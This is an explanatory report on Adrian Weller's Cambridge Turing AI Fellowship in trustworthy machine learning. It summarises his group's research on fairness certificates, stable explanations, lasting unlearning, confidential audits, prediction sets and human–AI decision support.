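# Adrian Weller's Turing AI Fellowship on trustworthy machine learning

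## What the fellowship funded and what it promised

Adrian Weller works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. He is a Director of Research at the University of Cambridge. According to his short University of Cambridge biography, *Adrian Weller*, he also heads Safe and Ethical AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and directs the Trust and Society programme at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

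On 27 November 2020 the UK government announced that Weller would receive a Turing AI Acceleration Fellowship, a five-year award for mid-career AI researchers. His project was titled "Trustworthy Machine Learning", a field that studies whether there are good reasons to rely on a learned model. People may rely on a model without such reasons, as when a patient trusts a diagnostic program that nobody has checked. Weller proposed to look for good reasons in a model's fairness, interpretability and robustness.

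### The scheme and its money

Weller was one of fifteen new fellows, whom the government backed with £20 million. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together the country's public research funders, delivers the fellowships through one of its councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). The Alan Turing Institute, the government's Office for AI and the business department were partners in the scheme. Outside partners had by then promised more than £10 million in cash and in kind across the fifteen projects. Because several applicants relied heavily on fundamental mathematics, a separate programme for the mathematical sciences added another £2.3 million.

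The fifteen awards were the middle strand of a larger plan. After a review of the UK's AI industry, ministers had set aside £46 million in the 2018 budget to attract AI researchers and keep them in the country. The Alan Turing Institute ran a first round of five fellowships in 2019. The Acceleration Fellowships came next, and from 2021 a third strand went to researchers who already led their fields. The UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* describes the purpose of the middle strand as speeding up the careers of promising researchers, so that each would rank among the world's leaders by the end of the five years. The money was therefore meant to build careers and research groups as well as to answer particular questions, so a list of results only partly measures what it bought. The wider scheme was still adding fellows in November 2026, including the two academics in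 Oxford University's *New Turing AI Fellows will help strengthen the UK's AI capability* (2026).

Trust was a common theme in the 2020 round. Ivan Tyukin, then at the University of Leicester, proposed AI systems that would be robust, explainable and certifiable. Sebastian Stein at Southampton wanted systems that involve citizens in decisions instead of treating them as suppliers of data, and Christopher Nemeth at Lancaster planned decision tools that explicitly account for their own uncertainty. Weller's project combined general theory with applications in criminal justice, a field that no other fellow in the round named.

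Weller's Turing AI Fellowship is easily confused with the title "Turing Fellow", which the Institute gives to academics it selects. Both the fellowship and the Institute are named after the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Data science and AI*, the Cambridge Centre for Data-Driven Discovery (C2D3) counted twenty-five Turing Fellows at Cambridge but only four holders of Turing AI Fellowships, including Weller. Cambridge holds Weller's award. He leads Safe and Ethical AI at the Institute in a separate role, although the Institute also helped to run the scheme that funds his fellowship.

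Weller's share of the £20 million is unclear. UKRI and the university announced only the total, and a search of Gateway to Research, UKRI's public grants database, did not find a record of his grant (EP/V025279/1). Without that record, the grant's exact start and end dates are also unclear. The fifteen projects ranged from pure theory to computing hardware that runs on light, so there is no reason to assume that each received an equal share.

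The database does hold a record for Tyukin, UKRI's *Turing AI Fellowship*, which gives some idea of how an award from this round can run, though its sums and dates apply only to Tyukin's award. The grant began on 1 January 2021 with a value of £1,463,403. When the award moved to King's College London in February 2022, it continued under a new grant number with a value of £1,301,722 and an end date of 31 December 2025.

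Weller's five-year fellowship would have ended in late 2025 if it began when it was announced, or some time in 2026 if it started late. Yet he still wrote on his own page, *Adrian Weller*, dated 15 July 2026, that he "holds" the fellowship. It may have started late or been extended, or he may not have updated the sentence. He does maintain the page, which lists papers from 2026 conferences, but people update publication lists far more often than biographies. The government's list of fellows does not settle the question because officials last revised it in February 2025, before the five years had run out. The scheme's announcements include no notice of an extension, and the available evidence does not establish whether the fellowship has ended.

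### The promise as announced

The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge machine learning experts announced as Turing AI Fellows* begins its case for the project with two dangers, that machine learning systems will embed unfair biases and that they will create new vulnerabilities. Weller promised to develop "new theory and practical algorithms for trustworthy deployment". He would then ground the work in particular settings and involve the people who work there, on the view that the three properties interact, and sometimes conflict, in ways that only show up in context.

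A spam filter is an example of such a conflict. If its makers tell every sender exactly why it blocked a message, the explanation can help an honest shop fix its newsletter, but it can also help a fraudster get past the filter. Making the filter more interpretable has then made it somewhat less robust. The right balance depends on who is sending the messages and how much harm a bad one can do, and theory alone is not enough to decide it.

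Weller chose criminal justice and healthcare as the two areas of application. The university described them as "two domains with high stakes decisions and clear outcome goals". The high stakes are hard to dispute, but "clear outcome goals" fits healthcare better than criminal justice, where courts have to weigh punishment, public safety and rehabilitation against one another and people disagree about what a good outcome would be. Weller himself was more careful. He said machine learning offered "great hope" for more consistent and efficient judicial decisions and better results for patients, and in the same sentence warned of important ethical concerns.

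The public promise contains no numerical targets. It does not commit Weller to working with any particular court, police force or hospital, and it sets no date by which anyone should be using a method from the project. That is normal for fundamental research, and the full grant application may well have gone into more detail. But a promise this general is hard to break outright. New theory about fairness would satisfy part of it even if no court or hospital ever used the theory. Readers can still check whether the group produced new methods for each of the three properties, did real work in both areas of application, and involved practitioners.

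### Fairness, interpretability and robustness

Neither UKRI nor the university defined the three terms in announcing the award, and researchers use all of them in more than one way.

The National Academies' *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021), a summary of an American workshop, describes fair systems as ones whose outputs do not depend on irrelevant, sensitive personal attributes. Suppose two neighbours who drive the same model of car the same distance each year, and have never had an accident, ask for a quote on car insurance. If one of them gets a higher price because of a foreign-sounding surname, the pricing is unfair.

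In an advertisement for research fellows in Safe and Ethical AI, the Alan Turing Institute focused instead on groups, describing the work on fairness as measuring and reducing inappropriate bias against subgroups. A model can meet one of these standards and fail the other. An insurer could delete every surname from its data, so that no quote depends on one, and still charge an ethnic minority more on average because its model relies on postcodes and the minority lives mostly in a few of them. The insurer has a much stronger case that this is fair if the postcodes track the real rate of accidents than if they mostly track who lives there. Anyone who claims to have made a model fair therefore has to say in which sense.

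Interpretability is how far people can understand why a model gave a particular output. For example, a satnav might send a driver on a long detour. If the screen shows only the new route, the driver has no basis for judging it. If it also shows that the detour avoids a closed bridge, a driver who crossed that bridge ten minutes ago knows that the information is out of date and can ignore the advice. The National Academies' description covers both comprehending a system's outputs and interrogating them, and this driver does both. An explanation that merely reassured the driver would be much less useful, and it could do harm if it made a bad route look sensible.

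Robustness means that a wanted property survives when the inputs, the data or the model change. A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face should still unlock when the owner wears new glasses or stands in poor light, and it should stay locked when a thief holds up a photograph. The National Academies define a robust system as one whose outputs change predictably as its inputs change. The Alan Turing Institute asked for reliably good performance, for example within measurable bounds of uncertainty. The difference matters because a phone that never unlocks in the dark is predictable but does not perform well.

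Robustness can apply to properties other than accuracy. Fairness, for instance, should hold when conditions change, so an insurer's prices should stay fair when the company starts selling in a new city where different people live in different kinds of streets. Explanations should be robust too, since a reason that changes completely after a trivial change to the input is a weak one. Robustness, fairness and explainability were therefore not separate projects, and a method for one can fail because it neglects another.

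### Early hiring and human–machine teams

Part of the money went on researchers. In early 2021 Weller advertised posts at two levels of seniority, with applications due by 18 March and a start date of 1 October or sooner. Candidates could offer to work on any of the three properties. C2D3's *Research Assistant/Associate in Trustworthy Machine Learning (Fixed Term)*, the research centre's copy of the advertisement for the more junior post, also lists dealing with partners and organising workshops among the duties. It says that successful candidates would look at applications in "criminal justice (preferred) or healthcare". It also includes policy makers among the people the researchers would engage with, though the November announcement had not singled them out.

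In a message to a mailing list about the same vacancies, Weller wrote that one area of interest was good performance "not only of the AI system, but human-machine teams", which the announcement had not mentioned. The distinction is important in both of the chosen fields because a judge or a doctor usually makes the final decision and the model only advises. An accurate model can still make decisions worse if a doctor follows it when it is wrong and overrules it when it is right, and a mediocre model can be useful to someone who knows where it tends to fail.

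Weller mentioned human–machine teams as one interest within a programme on fairness, interpretability and robustness, and the funder never listed them as an aim. But his message dates from the first months of the award, so the group's later studies of how people use advice from AI were part of the plan from early on.

### Which papers count as the fellowship's

The fellowship's grant number is EP/V025279/1. Weller's papers usually acknowledge it alongside the Alan Turing Institute and the Leverhulme Trust, the charitable foundation that funds the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Weller has research posts at both the Institute and the Centre, and the acknowledgements don't show how much of the work each body supported.

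It would be hard to divide the credit even with full accounts, because the three bodies funded overlapping research. A paper on robustness from Weller's group, for example, could have come out of any of their programmes. The Institute's advertisement for Safe and Ethical AI covered fairness, interpretability, robustness, privacy and security. The University of Cambridge's *AI trust & transparency* describes a Leverhulme Centre project that set out to find ways of guaranteeing good performance in unforeseen settings, including proofs of accuracy and systems that detect when conditions have moved outside the range where they are reliable. Its researchers were also interested in collaboration between people and machines.

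The co-authors also bring their own funding. Weller's page lists a fellowship from the chipmaker Qualcomm for one doctoral student, Yanzhi Chen, and similar earlier awards to other group members from Google, Apple and Mozilla.

A paper's date is also a poor guide to whether the fellowship funded it. Weller's list of works from after 2020 includes a method for estimating ankle movement from wearable sensors, a way of training large language models with less computer memory, and several papers on planning for robots. The fellowship may have supported some of these, but their subjects are far from what was promised in November 2020, and their presence on the list proves only that Weller was an author.

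The safest rule is to call a paper a product of the fellowship only if its acknowledgements list EP/V025279/1, and to describe anything else as work from Weller's group during the fellowship. This rule will miss some papers, because authors sometimes forget to thank a funder. It can also overstate the grant's contribution, because a paper with forty authors and ten funders counts as much as one written entirely by Weller's own staff. UKRI's database could in principle provide a second check, since Tyukin's record there lists publications, collaborations and further grants. Without the matching record for Weller, the acknowledgements are the best evidence available.

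## Guarantees of fairness, stable explanations and lasting deletion

Weller's group has published work on all three properties he named in 2020. For fairness and interpretability, it produced certificates, which are mathematical guarantees that a property holds for every case in a stated set, not only for the cases tested. If a bank tests its loan model on 10,000 pairs of similar applicants and finds no unequal treatment, the model may still treat the next pair unequally. A certificate would rule that out for any pair in the stated set. For robustness, the group studied whether information deleted from a model stays deleted, and the evidence there comes only from experiments.

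### Treating similar people alike

Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly, under a stated measure of similarity. In *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, a paper the group produced during the fellowship, Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023) worked out how to prove that a neural network meets this requirement.

The condition starts with one person, described by a list of numbers x, such as income, age and savings. It needs a distance d between people, a threshold δ within which two people count as similar, and a tolerance ε for the difference between the model's outputs f. The model is fair to x if, for every person x′:

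d(x, x′) ≤ δ implies |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

Nobody can test every possible x′, so the method draws a box around x that is large enough to contain everyone similar, then calculates the range of values each neuron could take for inputs in that box. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up, so the ranges of its inputs determine the lowest and highest possible sums. If one input lies between 1 and 2, another lies between 3 and 5, and a neuron subtracts the second from the first, the result must lie between −4 and −1. The last layer's ranges enclose every output the network could give for a similar person. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

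Suppose a loan model scores applicants from 0 to 1, and the calculation shows that all applicants similar to one woman score between 0.55 and 0.63. Any two of those scores differ by at most 0.08, so the model passes at a tolerance of 0.10. The calculation can't certify it at 0.05, but that doesn't prove the model unfair, because the bounds may be loose. The box also contains some people who are not similar to her, and the arithmetic combines extremes that may never occur together. The true scores might range only from 0.57 to 0.60. Proving the model unfair at 0.05 would require finding a similar applicant whose actual score differs from hers by more than that.

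A fairness guarantee for one applicant does not cover other applicants. Earlier methods demanded fairness for every conceivable input, including, in the paper's example, a three-year-old billionaire who wants a small business loan. This took so much computation that training a network with only 32 hidden neurons could take 12 hours on a machine with several graphics processors. Wicker, Piratla and Weller took a middle course, starting from a sample of real people and seeking a guarantee for every population close to that sample.

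They measured closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the people in one data set would have to move, on average, to turn it into another. Moving a person means changing their income, age and so on. The guarantee covers every population within a chosen distance γ. To compute it, the method widens each person's box and searches for the division of the total widening that makes the average gap in scores as large as possible. Because widening a box can only raise its bound, the search can find the overall maximum. The widened boxes contain everyone a permitted shift could produce, so the true average gap cannot be larger than this maximum.

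An average gap of 0.04 across 1,000 people could mean no gap for 900 of them and a gap of 0.40 for the other 100. Anyone who needs a guarantee about a particular applicant therefore still has to run the check for that applicant, which is quick.

The experiments used six data sets, three older ones on income and credit and three from US census data for 2015 to 2021. Gender was the protected attribute in all of them. For the main comparison, the researchers trained networks with two layers of 256 neurons to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, had a job or had health insurance. The table compares networks from which gender was simply withheld with networks under the strictest form of fair training, which penalises the certified gap itself. The largest possible certified gap is 1, which provides no guarantee of fairness.

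| Prediction | Accuracy without gender | Certified gap | Accuracy with strictest fair training | Certified gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 82.0% | 1.000 | 72.5% | 0.042 |
| Employment | 80.9% | 0.999 | 72.4% | 0.067 |
| Health insurance | 72.1% | 1.000 | 68.1% | 0.071 |

Deleting the gender column therefore gave no guarantee. The strict guarantee lowered accuracy on income by 9.5 percentage points. A milder version, which penalises only the gaps around people in the sample, kept accuracy at 77.1% with a certified gap of 0.130. Many lenders would probably prefer the milder version.

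The small numbers in the table are also less exact than they look, because each is based on a sample of 1,000 people. At 95% confidence, the paper's formula for sampling error gives a margin of about 0.043, roughly as large as the best result, 0.042. This is a worst-case bound, so the real error is probably smaller, but a cautious regulator would read 0.042 as "below about 0.085".

The method was a clearer advance in scale, training networks of up to 4,096 neurons on a laptop in under an hour. The certified gap rose as the networks grew, though the researchers attributed this to looser arithmetic and not necessarily to less fair models. They also trained networks on Californian data and compared the certified upper bounds with the actual gaps in other states. The bounds overstated those gaps but were reasonably tight for networks trained to be fair.

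None of this helps if the similarity measure is wrong. In the experiments, a simple model learned from the data to predict gender from the other features, and the measure then ignored differences that pointed towards gender. A bank could instead choose a measure that treats applicants as dissimilar if only one has taken a career break. It could then mark down everyone who had taken one, most of them women, and still hold a valid certificate. The certification method can't detect this, but it requires the bank to write its measure down, where a regulator can dispute it. That is better than an assurance that the model is fair.

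Individual fairness also does not guarantee fairness between groups. On the income task, the model predicted a high income at different rates for men and women, with a gap of 0.074 under ordinary training. The strictest training removed this gap but raised a measure of the difference in their error rates from 0.027 to 0.094. Across all the tasks, measures of group fairness improved more often than they worsened.

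These results date from 2023 and cover networks smaller than many in practical use. Later researchers have mostly worked on making certificates usable by outsiders. In *FairProof*, Yadav and colleagues (2024) built a method for certifying neural networks that lets the public verify the results while the model stays secret. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* addresses the choice of covered set by proposing to certify a model on the data it receives in use. A certificate tied to a fixed data set can fail when the population changes or the provider misbehaves. The proposal removes much of the guesswork about γ, although it certifies group fairness rather than individual fairness.

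### Explanations that hold still

In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) used the same arithmetic of ranges to protect explanations based on gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input feature, showing how much the result would change if that feature rose slightly. The paper acknowledges the fellowship's grant, but Accenture and another EPSRC grant also supported the work.

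A model's slope can change wildly while its prediction hardly moves. For example, an invented model with one input, f(x) = 0.6 + 0.001 sin(1000x), always gives an output between 0.599 and 0.601. Its slope is cos(1000x), which swings between −1 and 1, and changing x by about 0.003 can take it from one extreme to the other. An explanation based on the slope could therefore show x strongly raising one person's score and strongly lowering the score of a practically identical person. Real networks have many inputs and no such simple formula, but their outputs can also have small, rapid variations.

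An attacker can exploit the ripples by slightly altering the input. A model's owner can also adjust its weights so that its predictions stay accurate but its explanations mislead. Weller and three co-authors had already examined in 2020 how this could conceal a model's bias.

To limit how much an explanation can change, Wicker, Heo and colleagues ran ranges forwards through the network, as in the fairness work, and then backwards through the calculation that produces the gradient. The ranges can describe uncertain inputs, uncertain weights or both. This gives a lower and upper limit on the slope for every feature. If the slope for savings must lie between 0.2 and 0.3, and the slope for gender between −0.01 and 0.02, no permitted change can make gender look more important than savings. The calculation takes about as much computation as four ordinary runs of the network.

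The researchers also added the total width of these ranges to the quantity that training minimizes. If the width falls to zero, the slopes are constant within the box and the network behaves like a straight line there. Reducing the width smooths out the ripples but also removes some of the flexibility that makes neural networks accurate.

They tested the method on six data sets, and it was the only training method that produced certificates on all of them. On two financial data sets, a simulated attacker tried to push gender into the five most important features of an explanation. The new training gave the best protection without reducing accuracy. It did reduce accuracy on images. For handwritten digits, accuracy fell by about 2% for each increase of 0.01 in the size of the input changes that training guarded against. It fell by 5% on pictures of skin conditions and by 3% on chest X-rays.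 The ordinary X-ray network resisted the attacks well even though they could not produce a meaningful certificate for it, so the lack of a certificate was again not evidence of a fault.

One experiment tested whether steadier explanations were also more useful. The researchers corrupted the labels in the financial data to create models with a known bias, and checked how much weight the explanations gave to the sensitive feature. The bias was much easier to see in explanations of networks trained with the new method than in those of the other networks. This is encouraging, because a stable explanation is of little use if it is wrong.

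The guarantee also covers only a limited range of changes to the model. On the medical images, it covered changes of up to 2.5% in each weight, and according to the paper, some model beyond the guaranteed range will always corrupt the explanation. An owner who wanted to hide a bias could make larger changes, so the certificate protects better against small accidental changes and outside tampering than against a dishonest owner. A later paper, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), speeds up formal checks of explanations by splitting difficult robustness questions into smaller ones, but it appears to deal with a different kind of explanation, so it is not a direct replacement.

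### Deletion that lasts

*From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, concerns the need for deleted information to stay deleted when the model is changed. The paper acknowledges the fellowship's grant.

People sometimes have good reason to want their data removed from a trained model, and the right to be forgotten was one of the original motives for research into how to do this. Deleting a photograph from a company's files does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. Training a new model without the photograph would remove that influence, but doing so for every request would cost far too much. Unlearning methods therefore adjust the existing model to try to approximate what retraining would have produced.

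Siddiqui and colleagues tested such methods on image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch for comparison. In the main experiment, the model had to forget 500 pictures of aeroplanes. The researchers chose unusual pictures because a model can recognise an ordinary aeroplane whether or not it has seen that picture before. A model retrained without the 500 pictures recognised about half of them, so successful unlearning should bring accuracy on them down to about 50% and keep it there.

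Several established methods lowered accuracy on the "deleted" pictures. The researchers then trained the models a little further, using only pictures that the models were supposed to remember. Accuracy on the deleted pictures climbed back to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%. The further training had not supplied the information, so it must have survived in the weights. A simple privacy test, used to infer whether a picture was in the training data, had performed close to chance on most of the methods, so a company relying on that test alone would have concluded that the deletion had worked.

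The models that recovered most easily had barely moved. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the distance between each model's weights before and after unlearning, and found that greater distance generally went with more lasting deletion. They proposed three ways to create separation:

- add random noise to all the weights and then repair the model with the data it may keep;
- reward distance from the original weights directly during training, which is the regularization of the paper's title;
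- train the model so that performance is poor halfway between the old weights and the new ones.

The noise method worked quickly. After one pass through the training data, the model recognised 44% of the deleted pictures, and further training raised this only to 61%. An older method, which keeps training on the retained data while shrinking the weights, had deleted nothing after one pass. After 100 passes with the older method, recognition fell to 42%, but further training raised it to 66%. The equivalent figures for noise were 46% and 59%. However, noise left the 100-pass models less accurate on ordinary test pictures, where they scored about 90% after the further training, compared with 93% for the older method.

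Rewarding distance gave mixed results. On a set of higher-resolution pictures, the model still recognised 84% of the deleted ones straight after unlearning, so it had not forgotten them very well. After further training it recognised 74%, compared with 64% for a retrained model and 93% for an established unlearning method. On a larger network with the same settings, the method became vulnerable again, and the researchers suspected that the settings needed adjusting. They ran each experiment only once, on the grounds that the differences were large. That is reasonable for the jump from 50% to nearly 100%, but less so for ranking methods a few points apart.

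The paper shows that some methods withstood the further training the researchers tried, but it does not certify deletion. Retraining from scratch remains the only sure way to remove the pictures' influence.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) have since corrected the idea that distance protects deletion. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, they tested it on language models, using a scale on which a perfect predictor of lasting deletion would score −1. Distance scored −0.36, while a measure of whether the changes fell on weights that matter more for the unwanted material than for everything else scored −0.78. Distance is a flawed measure because random damage can move a model a long way without removing anything in particular. Their own method, which deletes selected weights, resisted recovery better than rival methods but still reduced the models' general usefulness. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026)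 also warns that suppressing a language model's answers does not by itself make the deletion robust. The vulnerability that Siddiqui and colleagues measured in small image models therefore also affects much larger systems, and their remedy was a first step towards fixing it.

### Checking a model without seeing it

A certificate is of limited use to outsiders who must take a company's word for it, and companies often want to keep their models secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that something hidden has a stated property, without revealing anything else about it. *Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2023), work from the group during the fellowship, showed how a company could use such proofs to demonstrate that it had trained a decision tree, a model built from a series of simple questions, by a procedure designed to treat groups fairly. On four data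 sets, the company could satisfy an auditor in under two minutes. The guarantee assumes that the company is honest about its training data, a weakness that *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out. By 2026, *ZKBoost* had extended proofs of training to XGBoost, a popular method that combines many trees. Weller's collaborators had meanwhile turned to models that decline to answer when unsure. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025), which credits the fellowship in its acknowledgements, showed that a dishonest lender could train a model to report low confidence for people the lender wanted to avoid, while still making accurate predictions about them. The lender could then send those people into a long review instead of openly refusing them. The proposed defence compares reported confidence with actual accuracy. An auditor would have reason to suspect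 a model that reports 60% confidence about a group but is right 95% of the time. A zero-knowledge proof confirms that the confidence figures come from the real model, but the auditor can detect the manipulation only if the test data include enough people from the targeted group.

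## Helping people decide with AI

A dishonest lender can misuse a model's uncertainty estimates, but when reported honestly they help the person who makes the final decision. A doctor who knows that a model's prediction from a scan is uncertain can order another test. Weller's hiring notices had mentioned human–machine teams as an interest, and the group went on to study what information a model should provide to people and when it should provide none.

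### Lists of possible answers

Most classifiers give one answer, even when a second is nearly as likely. In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) tested whether people do better with a prediction set, a list of possible answers designed to contain the right one a chosen percentage of the time. The paper acknowledges the fellowship's grant.

The lists came from conformal prediction, a method that works with almost any classifier. Suppose a clinic has a model that identifies rashes from photographs, and wants lists that contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time. It would proceed as follows:

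1. Take 99 photographs that the model has never seen and whose true diagnoses the clinic knows.
2. Give each photograph an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cut-off.
4. For a new photograph, list every diagnosis whose error score would be no higher than the cut-off.

If the 90th score is 0.8, every diagnosis with a probability of 0.2 or more goes on the list. For a new patient, the model might give 0.50 to eczema, 0.30 to psoriasis, 0.15 to ringworm and 0.05 to scabies. The list is then eczema and psoriasis.

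The 90% figure comes from ranking the error scores. If the new patient is like the earlier 99, the new score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100. It has a 90% chance of being in the first 90, and if it is, the right diagnosis is on the list. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will produce long lists. It fails if the patients change, for example because the clinic opens a branch where different rashes are common.

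The guarantee also holds only on average, not for each case. If four in five patients have light skin, the lists could contain the right diagnosis for 95% of them but for only 70% of patients with dark skin, and the overall rate would still be 90%. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that applied researchers sometimes wrongly describe the guarantee as personalized. They also point out that a list does not show which of its entries is more likely, so the doctor no longer learns that the model favoured eczema.

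In their first experiment, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller asked 30 people recruited online to name what they saw in 18 small photographs. Half saw the model's single best guess and half saw a list of possible answers. The best guess was wrong for six photographs, while the lists always included the right answer. Even so, both groups got 76% right. People with lists found the model more useful and trusted it more. The paper's abstract reports that lists improve team performance, but here they improved these ratings, not accuracy. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

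### Handing cases back

Some lists are too long to help. On the same collection of photographs, which has 100 categories, one standard version of the method listed more than 15 labels for a fifth of the images. A doctor given 15 possible diagnoses still has most of the work to do, and may settle on a wrong one they would not otherwise have considered.

The group's remedy was deferral, in which a model hands a case to a person instead of giving a prediction. Training gives the network an extra answer, "ask the person", and rewards it for choosing that answer on images the person would get right. The researchers then set the cut-off using only the cases that the model keeps. The cut-off usually falls because many of the hard cases are gone. If it fell from 0.8 to 0.6 in the clinic, a diagnosis would need a probability of at least 0.4 to get on the list, and only eczema would remain on the patient's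 list. The 90% guarantee would then cover only the patients whose cases the model kept.

In tests on the photographs, handing over 20% of the images cut the average list from 3.75 labels to 2.36. The paper's proof that deferral removes wrong labels from the lists has a gap, because it relies on a better average score always meaning a stricter cut-off. A rule that handed over only moderately hard cases could improve the average but leave the hardest cases as a larger share of the rest, which would loosen the cut-off. The lists did get shorter in every comparison the researchers ran, which is better evidence than the proof.

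A second experiment, with 60 people and 15 different photographs, compared ordinary lists with the new scheme. Under the new scheme, participants saw shorter lists for 12 photographs. For the other three, they saw only a message that the model was unsure and they would have to answer without its help.

| Experiment | What people saw | Correct answers | Usefulness (1–10) | Trust (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
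| 30 people, 18 images | Single guess | 76% | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| 30 people, 18 images | List | 76% | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| 60 people, 15 images | List | 67% | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| 60 people, 15 images | Shorter lists and deferral | 76% | 7.9 | 8.0 |

Deferral raised accuracy by nine percentage points, but the choice of photographs favoured it. The researchers picked 12 of the 15 photographs from images where the new scheme had shortened the list without losing the right answer, and the other three because the ordinary list did not contain it. Lists with a 90% guarantee should omit the right answer for about one image in ten, but the ordinary lists omitted it for one in five of these photographs.

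When the list contained only wrong labels, people chose one of them 93% of the time. People who saw no suggestion did better, but judging by the reported averages, they got only about three in ten of these images right. Deferral seems to have helped here mostly by removing a misleading suggestion, and much less by drawing on what people knew. On the other 12 images, shorter lists raised accuracy from 81% to 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. The abstract reports 120 participants, but the groups in the paper add up to 110, including 20 people who took a separate test of unaided accuracy.

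Later work gives more reason to think that lists can improve decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), 1,600 people played a game about fighting wildfires. An AI agent trained for the game limited the moves they could choose from. They scored about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the agent. Participants in the Cambridge experiments could ignore the list, so they also had to judge when to rely on it.

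It is harder to judge whether prediction sets help people decide in medicine. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) applied them to recent cancer models, and in 79.7% of the cases that a model got wrong, the set contained the right label. This could help doctors keep a dangerous possibility in mind, but the figure comes from the models' outputs and does not measure how often a doctor would choose correctly from the set.

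### Fitting the help to the person

A deferral rule that suits one doctor may be wrong for a colleague with different strengths. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Modiste, a system that learns which form of help suits each person. Weller co-authored the paper, which appeared at a major AI conference in 2025 and acknowledges the fellowship's grant.

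Modiste has no data on a new user, so it starts with an assumed error rate of 50% for every form of help. After each decision, it records the question, the help it offered and whether the person was right. For a new question x, the more successful of its two versions finds the most similar past questions and calculates r(x, A), the person's error rate on them with each form of help A. It then chooses the A with the lowest r(x, A), after an adjustment that makes rarely tried forms of help more likely to be chosen.

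For example, a student might get one of five similar maths questions wrong alone and three of five wrong with a chatbot. The estimated error rates are 0.2 and 0.6, so Modiste hides the chatbot on the next question of that kind. It might still show the same student the chatbot for biology questions.

The researchers tested Modiste on two tasks. Thirty people sorted 100 pictures of animals, either alone, with a model's prediction or with a summary of other people's answers. The researchers had corrupted some pictures so that each source of help was reliable for some animals and poor for others. Another 50 people answered 60 questions on maths, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, either alone or with answers from a language model. For comparison, some participants always got the same form of help, and others got the form chosen by a majority vote of the policies learned for ten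 earlier users.

On the pictures, the version of Modiste that looked up similar cases led to fewer errors than any alternative. On the questions, people did better with Modiste than alone, but no better on average than when they were always shown the language model's answer. Most people did better with the language model, which left little to personalize. Similarly, in simulations based on 20 other participants, personalization helped simulated users whose best source of help varied by subject, but made no difference to those who did equally well with every source. In the slides *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Bhatt nevertheless presents the tie on the questions as a gain, because Modiste achieved similar performance at a lower cost.

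The result on the pictures is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers designed the task so that people would need different help for different animals. They also tested each version of the system on only five users and scored each user on their last ten decisions. Modiste also needs immediate feedback on whether each answer was right. A quiz can provide that, but a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was correct.

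The language model was text-davinci-003, an old model by now. It was weak at maths, and Modiste often learned to hide its maths answers from people who were good at the subject. Current models make far fewer mistakes on school-level questions, so always showing the model's answer would probably be even harder to beat today. Personalization helps more when people know things that the model does not.

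### Information and trust

Transparency means giving the people affected by or responsible for a system relevant information about it, including its uncertainty. More information does not always lead people to trust a model when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022) reviewed the research in *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence* and described attitudes ranging from loafing, where people accept whatever the machine recommends, to opposition, where they reject all of it. Their ideal, vigilance, lies in between.

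The group wrote the review during the fellowship. It credits a Turing AI Fellowship, but the grant number it gives differs from Weller's by one digit, almost certainly by mistake.

How often people agree with a model does not show whether they are vigilant. If a model is right about 90 patients in 100, a doctor who agrees with it 90% of the time may have rejected all ten of its mistakes, or may have rejected ten correct suggestions and accepted all ten mistakes.

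Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller thought transparency might be crucial to keeping people vigilant, but warned against equating transparency with explanations of the algorithm. They suggested that people might benefit more from knowing a model's confidence and track record, or from a system that moves tasks between person and machine as conditions change.

Later studies support the warning about explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people reading brain scans to defer to it even when it was wrong. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models rarely make mistakes, but they may explain those mistakes even more convincingly. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a tool that let 16 clinicians inspect its reasoning made them more confident in their decisions but did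 not make their diagnoses significantly more accurate. The prediction sets in the Cambridge experiment had also raised trust without raising accuracy.

The evidence for showing people an AI system's confidence is weaker. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) reports that people worked better with an automated aid after instructions explained simple features of its algorithm, but that a valid confidence figure on each trial did not help. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) also found a benefit from transparency but none from confidence information. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw an image classifier's predictions about blood cells with its uncertainty scores, and still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses.

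A model's confidence figure reflects only the information the model was given. Hullman and colleagues show that even a perfectly calibrated probability can lead to a worse decision if the person sets aside better information of their own. A model might correctly give patients with a certain medical record an 80% chance of recovery, but a doctor who has just learned that one of them stopped taking the tablets should put that patient's chance lower.

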